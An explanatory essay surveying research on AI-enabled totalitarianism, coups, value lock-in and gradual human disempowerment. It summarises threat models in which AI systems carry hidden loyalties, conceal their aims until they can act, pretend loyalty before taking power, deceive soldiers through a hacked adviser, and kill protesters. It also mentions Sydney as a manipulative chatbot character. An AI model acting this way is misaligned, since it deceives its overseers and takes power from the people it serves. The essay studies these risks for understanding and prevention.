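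The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inherent or lucky. The evidence is thin, because the communist governments of the Soviet bloc fell together and count as roughly one observation. Caplan still thinks the evidence shows that these regimes could have lasted much longer. The Nazis faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their governments were very secure while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

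Succession was therefore the weak point. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev began reforms that got out of control. The party could have promoted only hardliners, but senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they kept secretly losing faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from the rest of the world and fall behind rivals who might one day remove it at little risk to themselves.

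This dilemma disappears if no free countries remain. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely, because its officials would have no better society to compare it with and no rival could overtake it. Caplan thinks that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century.

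In 2008, Caplan worried mostly about biological technologies. A regime might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of the party, drugs to make people docile, or medicine to keep a dictator alive. He expected better surveillance to have little effect on how long a regime lasts. Soviet leaders after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and watching ordinary citizens more closely would not have exposed a reformer at the top.

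### Emergence, domination and entrenchment

In 2024, Stephen Clare applied similar reasoning to AI in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Clare argues that totalitarianism could ruin humanity's whole future only if a totalitarian regime emerged, dominated all or much of the world, and entrenched itself indefinitely.

Emergence is the easiest condition to meet. V-Dem, a democracy research institute, classifies about half the world's countries as autocracies. In a fifth of countries, citizens can't vote for their leaders or legislature. Most autocracies are not totalitarian, but Clare expects some totalitarian regimes to exist for decades at least.

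No state has come close to dominating the world. The British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land and people at its peak, and communist governments ruled about a third of the world's population in the mid-1980s. Clare describes two ways a future regime could go further. A state with far better AI than its rivals could gain such a lead in weapons, intelligence and hacking that it could conquer them, or threaten them until they gave in. Or a totalitarian movement could take over a government that is already powerful, as the Nazis did in Germany, or a future world body.

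Entrenchment requires the regime to overcome all three forces that ended earlier tyrannies:

- **Outside competition.** After using AI to get ahead, the regime could monitor everyone else's technology and attack anyone who began to catch up.
- **Internal resistance.** Surveillance and lie detection could expose opponents before they organise. Soldiers have sometimes refused to carry out a tyrant's orders, and autonomous weapons would not.
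- **Succession.** AI systems don't age. A dictator could put one in charge of the army, the police and the computer networks, with instructions to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death.

A permanent AI successor goes further than anything in Caplan's chapter, because it would leave no vacancy for a reformer to fill. Genetic screening would only make a reformer less likely to reach the top. However, a ruler's death may matter less than Caplan supposed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if people did not age. The two findings are compatible, because Caplan was writing about totalitarian leaders, and Stalin and Mao did die in office. But Sandberg's figure suggests that an immortal ruler would mainly help a regime that had already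 dealt with its other enemies.

Clare also describes a more limited outcome, in which a totalitarian government locks in its rule over one large country. The government could buy, copy or steal the necessary AI instead of inventing it. Clare thinks control of a single powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. This would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition as long as most of humanity stayed free, but a large share of the world's people could live under permanent oppression.

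### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a permanent tyranny could also begin in an established democracy. Their report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

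Even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but the plotters needed the rest of the army to stand aside. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this protection.

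One danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. In the paper's example, an army facing tensions with a rival country buys robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this stage, since a leader may want obedient robots for ordinary reasons and only later realize that they make a coup possible.

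AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already built simple demonstrations of AI that conceals its aims until it can act on them. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI companies, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might notice and object. Each generation of AI would help build the next, so a hidden loyalty could spread long before an army began inspecting the systems it was buying. Detection methods will improve too, but inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

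Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rising costs, government centralisation and AI that speeds up AI research could reduce the number of leading projects. Within each project, security rules could restrict the best system to a handful of executives or officials. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. In one of their stories, which doesn't require robots, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that most of the armed forces use and makes it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support, so soldiers who might have resisted decide that it is too late.

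Another of their stories combines all three dangers. In 2030, the US government puts a single director in charge of all advanced AI development. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has the systems build secret loyalty to him into all their successors. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He seems to believe he is preventing a disaster, which makes the story more plausible than one about a man who set out to become a tyrant.

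After the coup, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force because the economy would no longer need the strikers. If the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, its leader might also be able to dominate the rest of the world.

Plotters would not always need better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues see a serious risk even if several companies have similar systems, and a head of state whose robot army obeys only him already has the force he needs. A plot that relies on exclusive access does need a large lead, because people with the same capabilities could keep one another in check. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the others. Caplan replied in 2008 that modern communications would make it very hard to keep a monopoly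 for long enough. The newer argument is that a short monopoly might be sufficient, because if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in capability before a rival copied anything.

### Why perfect obedience makes it worse

In a coup, the AI can do exactly what its owner wants, whereas in most extinction scenarios the danger is an AI that disobeys. Throughout history, people's reluctance to follow cruel or illegal orders has limited what rulers could do, and a perfectly obedient AI army would remove that limit. Solving alignment in the narrow sense, by making AI share its developer's goals, would therefore make a coup more likely to succeed and the resulting regime harder to remove.

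Misaligned AI would not protect democracy either. Davidson and colleagues point out that plotters might unknowingly use AI systems that only pretended to be loyal. The coup could succeed, and the systems could later take power for themselves. Only obvious misalignment would be likely to deter the plotters.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to build AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup, even when a commander insists that the order is legal. This is difficult to specify because a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and the AI would have to choose between them. An army of machines that overrules its commanders is also what people who worry about AI takeover most want to avoid. A short list of forbidden acts, such as helping to dissolve a legislature or tampering with another system's loyalties, would leave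 less to the AI's judgement than a general instruction to behave ethically. But armies may resist even a short list, because current military AI is designed to follow instructions and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law.

Some of Davidson and colleagues' other proposals rely less on the AI's judgement. Governments could buy military AI from several developers and divide command of it among several officials. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and companies could give more people access to their strongest systems. A determined leader could cancel many of these measures. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so removing such opportunities could prevent most attempts.

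### How long could it last?

Little technical work used to support the claim that AI could make a regime permanent. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could decide humanity's long-term future. He called his discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it drew on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel wrote with Finnveden and Shulman, makes the case in detail.

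Finnveden and colleagues consider an important feature of the long-term future locked in when it has become predictable, meaning that only a few of the many ways it could have turned out remain likely. Under Ord's definition, a feature is locked in when it is almost impossible to change. They prefer their own definition because AI systems designed to dislike change might be able to alter their society and still never do it.

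Their argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim such AI would let people preserve a detailed set of values without losing any information and build institutions that faithfully pursue those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

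Preserving the values relies on digital error correction. Suppose that one stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong after a year, that errors in different copies are independent, and that a computer repairs the copies every year by majority vote. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability of about 3 × 0.01² = 0.0003. With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the probability falls to about 10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001. Each extra pair of copies makes an error roughly 30 times less likely, so preserving the values for a very long time takes little extra storage. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also have to keep copies in many places.

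Books can preserve words for thousands of years, but readers disagree about how to apply them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole artificial minds, or copies of human ones, that could give an opinion on cases their creators never imagined.

Keeping those minds loyal is harder. An AI has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns might change its goals. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no time to change. It could also give the evidence to several copies in different orders and see whether they agree. If some line of thought kept causing trouble, the institution could forbid it or, in the extreme case, halt all philosophical and technological progress. Caplan had argued that a regime without rivals can survive stagnation.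 Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of their argument and admit that they cannot rule out every source of change.

Once dominant, such an institution would have little to fear from outside. Its AI systems could survive a volcanic winter on nuclear power, and they could watch people closely enough to prevent anyone from building powerful weapons or a rival state. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society willing to stagnate could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. They think it more likely than not that, barring an encounter with aliens, a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

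These claims are about feasibility, and they assume an institution that already dominates the world. They show that a global tyranny could last if it came to power, but not how likely that is. The same methods could also protect a good institution, for example by making basic rights permanent while leaving everything else to voters. A ruler could lock things in gradually, first securing a few decades in power and then using them to secure a few centuries more. People might therefore be unable to tell when their last chance to change course was about to pass.

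### Facial recognition and protest in China

Existing states offer some evidence about whether AI weakens resistance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinese police forces used facial recognition. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched about three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang Province, for instance, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

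Police forces bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a district was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the following three months were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside police control. They found that the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution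 cameras, while cameras alone had no clear effect.

The researchers also checked whether better-run or more modern local governments could explain the result. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest, which suggests that the effect came from police use. But AI was not randomly assigned to districts, so some other difference between them could be involved. The estimate is also not very precise. In the simplest analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it reaches the stricter 5 per cent level when the researchers account for population.

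Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, early example of the shift from people to machines that worries Davidson and colleagues. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Caplan expected repressive regimes to have trouble innovating. In this industry, repression seems to have helped innovation, although China traded with the world throughout the period and was far more open than the state he had in mind.

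Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their study measures local unrest over a few years, and it cannot show whether facial recognition would help a regime survive a change of leader or a stronger foreign rival. If Caplan is right that totalitarian regimes were already secure against their own populations, reducing unrest by a quarter would add little to the regimes' lifespan.

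### Could AI weaken a ruler instead?

Earlier technologies often helped people to resist. Fax machines and photocopiers let people in communist countries learn about the outside world and organise, and several studies cited by Beraja and colleagues found that social media supported protest movements. AI might also help people to resist by translating banned news, securing their messages or finding flaws in government systems. Clare recommends developing technologies that help individuals more than rulers, but warns that they are hard to identify. Encryption, for example, can hide a regime's activities as well as hiding dissidents from the police.

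Past experience may be a poor guide here. A government could not easily stop people from using a photocopier once they had one, but anyone who relies on AI running in a large data centre needs the owner's permission. Whether AI favours resistance therefore depends a good deal on whether capable systems remain available outside the government's control.

Rulers also have reason to distrust their own AI. A dictator who replaces generals with machines no longer has to worry about a general's ambition, but now depends on whoever built the machines. The hidden loyalties that could bring a company executive to power could also be used against a dictator. An AI that merely seemed loyal would be more dangerous still, because it would already run the army. A cautious dictator might therefore keep human officers, who could mutiny. Finnveden and colleagues think extensive testing and tools for reading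 an AI's internal reasoning could eventually solve the problem, though they stress that nobody has yet solved alignment. The danger of a permanent dictatorship is greatest if those methods become reliable while only a few people control the AI systems.

### How likely is it?

Clare offers a rough calculation for about the next century. It does not assign a number to emergence, domination and entrenchment separately. It multiplies three other probabilities:

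- a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible
- a 25 per cent chance that, if so, a leader or group tries it
- a 5 per cent chance that an attempt gives them a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeeds

The result is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent. Clare is very unsure about all three numbers, and the result is sensitive to them. If half of all attempts succeeded, for example, the risk would be about 3 per cent.

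The second number looks low given the article's examples. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people in the hope of living longer. If the technology existed for decades, some ruler would very likely try to use it. Treating an attempt as certain would raise the total to 1.25 per cent. The 5 per cent chance of success partly reflects Clare's expectation that other countries would fight back, so the low total does not justify their doing less to resist. If "rivals" means other states, the calculation also leaves out a regime that entrenches itself in one country without defeating any others.

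Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He also said how certain developments would change his estimate.

| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| No further information | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening becomes available under extensive government regulation | 10% |
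| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5 per cent is about 0.5 per cent per century, which is close to Clare's figure. The agreement means little, because both numbers are guesses about different events. The differences among Caplan's estimates are more informative. The risk is 250 times higher with a single world government than with many countries, while different rules for genetic screening change it by a factor of about three. His numbers also imply at most a 20 per cent chance of a world government arising, since 20 per cent multiplied by the 25 per cent risk under such a government already gives the full 5 per cent.

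### Could preventing other catastrophes lead to tyranny?

Based on these estimates, Caplan worries most that exaggerated fears of other disasters might lead to a worse one, a totalitarian world government. People who fear climate change, pandemics or dangerous technology often call for stronger global institutions. He thinks such institutions could gradually become a world government, and that a democratic one could later turn totalitarian with no free country left outside it.

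Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Clare also thinks the world may need international bodies with real enforcement powers, for example to stop a dictator from secretly developing dangerous AI. But a body that can monitor and shut down every large data centre would be very useful to anyone who took control of it. Clare does not claim to know how to balance the two risks, and recommends research into institutions that intrude as little as possible. Davidson and colleagues similarly advise governments not to centralise AI development in national projects unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

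Caplan concedes that if humanity were doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. So the disagreement is partly about how likely the other catastrophes are and how much central power it takes to prevent them. A treaty that lets countries inspect one another's data centres would not change the number of independent countries, which is the factor that matters most in his estimates. It would create the danger he fears if the inspectors gradually acquired the powers of a government. He describes such a path for environmental policy, in which a global agency with enough authority to succeed ends up running much of its members' domestic affairs.

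## How could economic competition leave people powerless without anyone intending it?

In some scenarios, people lose power even though no person or AI system sets out to take it. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper than human judgement. Those that refuse grow more slowly and eventually make up only a small part of the economy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's total output starts at 100. Firms without human decision-makers produce 10 per cent of it and grow by 8 per cent a year, while all other firms grow by 3 per cent.

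| Year | Output of firms run by people | Output of firms run by AI | Share of firms run by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 218 | 101 | 32% |
| 60 | 530 | 1,013 | 66% |

The AI-run firms overtake the others after about 46 years. By year 60, the firms run by people produce almost six times as much as at the start, so people could become much richer while losing most of their influence. The result depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If the AI-run firms grew by 4 per cent a year instead of 8, their share after 60 years would be only 17 per cent.

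AI-run firms could take a larger share of the economy without making people powerless, if people own the firms and decide how to spend the profits. Much of the debate about these scenarios is over whether owning the firms would still give people control.

### Getting what we can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. For example, a campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning lets people try far more strategies, so it widens the gap between how well they can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

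People then direct AI at measurable substitutes for what they want. Companies pursue profit, and eventually make most of it by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors still own shares, but their advisers deceive them about what their money achieves. For a while, people correct these problems by choosing better measures and banning the worst practices. In the end, the systems become too complicated for human reasoning, so people have to use AI for the corrections too, and that AI also pursues something measurable.

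In Christiano's scenario, many people sense that something has gone wrong, and populist movements demand reform but don't know what to aim at. Some states slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether there is a problem, because incomes are rising and the manipulation looks much like ordinary lobbying. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano added that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly machines, would oppose it.

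The AI systems in this story are misaligned in the usual sense because they pursue a measured target instead of the intended one. Later versions of the story are meant to reach a similar ending with AI systems that mostly do what their owners ask.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines software companies selling an AI assistant for managers. The assistant can do almost all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the rest of the economy. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous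 retirement packages.

Consumers get a flood of cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because the main test in competition law is whether consumers are better off. Even board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that the companies don't, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

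Critch tells the story three ways. In one version managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut down the web of companies, but officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

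All three versions end the same way because competition to produce drives each of them. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. A member who wanders off soon catches up, and it makes little difference who leads. Shutting down one company would therefore achieve little. Critch wants developers to align individual systems, but also wants societies to reduce the competitive pressure.

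Christiano objected that the story still depends on misaligned AI. A company whose AI served its shareholders would automate and trade just as efficiently, but it would spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. Shareholders need food and oxygen, so their AI would work as hard to secure these as to build factories. An AI chief executive could also warn the board about where things were heading. Critch's original text partly supports this objection, because it describes the companies' real objectives as opaque products of training for good business results.

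Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. At first the AI chief executive consults the board regularly. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all boards keep the meetings, but they fail to agree on it. Critch sees a milder form of the problem in companies today, a comparison that the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross have also made.

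Christiano and Critch also disagree about whether companies could look after people and still compete. Christiano thinks they could, because it would take such a small share of a rich machine economy. Critch accepts this for the long run but fears that firms with no aim except growth could win early on. His reply explains how boards could lose oversight better than it explains why their AI would let them die. Board members who want speed also want to stay alive, and they could instruct the AI to keep people alive without holding regular meetings. The extinction ending is more plausible if the AI is seriously misaligned, or if most people own no part of the companies.

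### Robots as workers and voters

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, shareholders lose their claim on the profits because robots earn money for themselves. The story begins in 2026, when language models take over business correspondence and customers come to prefer them to human staff. From 2027, humanoid robots become common as assistants, and many people consider them friends. People then debate whether robots are sentient, and many robots argue that they are, because people trained or asked them to. Some places grant robots legal rights. AI systems advise politicians who promise to follow their advice, and later AI systems stand for office themselves.

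In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon outnumber people as consumers and voters. Landowners then find that solar panels and other machine infrastructure earn more than crops. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the survivors starve within a few years.

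This version depends on legislatures taking several deliberate and visible steps, such as giving robots the vote. At each step, opponents would have a clear decision to oppose, unlike in the production web. Some voters might still support robot rights for good moral reasons, especially if they came to believe robots could suffer.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. As AI replaces people, both forms of influence weaken, and institutions can drift away from human interests even if every AI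 system does what its operator asked.

The economy responds to people because they are its workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent of that output for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money and the customer has earned some too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI could do nearly all mental work.

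Other pressures besides competition also push employers to automate. A company can copy an AI system quickly, while a skilled worker needs years of training. Employers have to follow minimum-wage and safety laws for people, and few such rules apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which makes the AI more necessary. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If the teams' output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values before AI replaces anyone completely.

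Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, but most economic activity serves AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the comfortable period might be long. He expects the danger to come after the economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. Keeping an acre of land for one family might then seem selfish to a society that could use the same resources to run millions of digital minds.

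**Culture** includes beliefs, customs and art. Kulveit and colleagues compare these to living things that spread and compete. Useful ideas, such as recipes and money, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideas spread too, but an ideology that destroyed its followers had nobody left to pass it on. If AI systems write, recommend and consume much of culture, an ideology hostile to humans could survive without human believers.

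Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023, is an early example of a character that spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm.

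People would have ordinary reasons to let AI into their culture. AI offers patience and affection that other humans often can't, and anyone who avoids it may miss what everybody else is watching or discussing. Faster cultural change would also leave societies less time to develop resistance, as they slowly did to spam and online radicalisation. In the milder outcome, human culture might resemble that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make remarkable art but have little influence over the states they live in.

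*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of the process, because it gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence that this has begun, it says recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. Its only source is a 2014 book chapter, which is thin support for such a large claim.

**The state** has needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn autocracies into democracies after two generations. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. AI could replace all these contributions. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws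 to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The law could become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can spread harm to one another as well as correct one another's failures. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. Attempts to fix one system can move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of the job market, while the state no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect people, it gains power over what they believe. If voters take more direct control of the state to prevent this, manipulated public opinion becomes more dangerous.

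The proposed remedies include tracking AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving each person an AI delegate to represent their interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more a limit costs companies and countries, the more reason they have to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

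### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies invest in people for two reasons: people generate taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. They predict that companies will automate from the bottom up, first freezing entry-level hiring and then laying off more senior staff. A state that no longer earned anything from educated workers would have little financial reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

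Drago and Laine's evidence comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil or minerals has less reason to develop a population worth taxing. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse will have taken hold when governments get similar shares of their revenue from AI companies and other large businesses.

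These figures also show the limits of the comparison. Norway and the Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources, yet Norway is one of the world's richest countries, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine attribute the difference to the strong democracy and honest bureaucracy Norway already had when it found oil. They also cite a study that found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic ones did not. On this evidence, established democracies have a better chance of avoiding the harm than the word "curse" suggests.

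Autocracies also vary in how well their people fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from resources per person, and each had a single ruler from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Political scientists attribute Oman's welfare state largely to its rulers' fear of revolt. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia as living in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

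Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. Surveillance and cheap drones would greatly reduce the threat from a revolt like the one Oman's rulers feared.

### Would the owners stay in control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson doubts that the process would disempower everyone. He argues that people who lose their wages may still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, and AI can invest it for them. Rich people would also remain the main customers for culture, so they would influence what AI produced. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers about the danger and agree to avoid it. Davidson therefore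 expects power to end up with a small elite. If developers solve alignment, he guesses that this is about ten times more likely than a future in which nobody keeps any power.

In the discussion of Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that formal ownership may not bring control. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the people who nominally lead it. Duvenaud gave Wiblin the similar example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had all the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

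One reader answered that English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in another revolt. That history looks more like an open AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence. The examples also give little evidence that losing power threatens survival, since kings and aristocrats lost much of theirs but remained comfortable. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep a small share of the wealth forever.

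Even if Davidson is right, most people own too little to live on without wages. They would depend on state payments or a few investments, and could not make up a loss by working. Davidson accepts this danger. He also wrote a more convincing story of universal disempowerment, in which about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Slightly misaligned AI makes money, so people adopt beliefs that justify using it and stop buying AI that tells them unwelcome truths. Everyone's share of control shrinks, including the elite's. He still considers this unlikely, because radical cultural change often happens when an older generation dies off, which he does not expect in this future. He also expects power to be more concentrated than in the story, which would make cooperation easier.

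### What the scenarios leave out

In a 2026 critique, Jedlička focuses more on what everyone else would do. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in an account of harms that build up over time, describe feedback that makes a problem worse but not feedback that slows it down. He attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and society adapts.

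Jedlička's alternative starts from the idea that people respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. If workers blame AI for layoffs, they may organise against it whether or not AI was the cause. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI, and protesters have held hunger strikes against the development of more powerful systems. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may organise more effectively because many of them are skilled professionals.

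He expects opposing camps to form. People whose jobs or companionship depend on AI might defend it, while those who have lost work or independence might fight it. He also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union's worker protections might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI to keep control, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of powerful AI change society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

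Christiano's story has reform movements, Critch's has citizens asking for a shutdown, and Critch and Tsimerman's has violent protests, so the criticism is too strong if it means that these writers forgot about resistance. The weakness is that resistance in their stories always fails, usually within a sentence or two. But Jedlička's own examples don't show that it would succeed, since he acknowledges that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived direct effect.

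Duvenaud had already described this kind of conflict to Wiblin. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs but have no workable way to slow automation. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, he thinks governments would restrict civil liberties to avoid collapse, so resistance could speed up the loss of freedom. The argument holds only if governments would win, which depends on whether they still needed human police and soldiers for the crackdown.

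### Would resistance come in time?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so dependence on AI alone is not enough. People would resist in time if they recognised the problem while they could still act.

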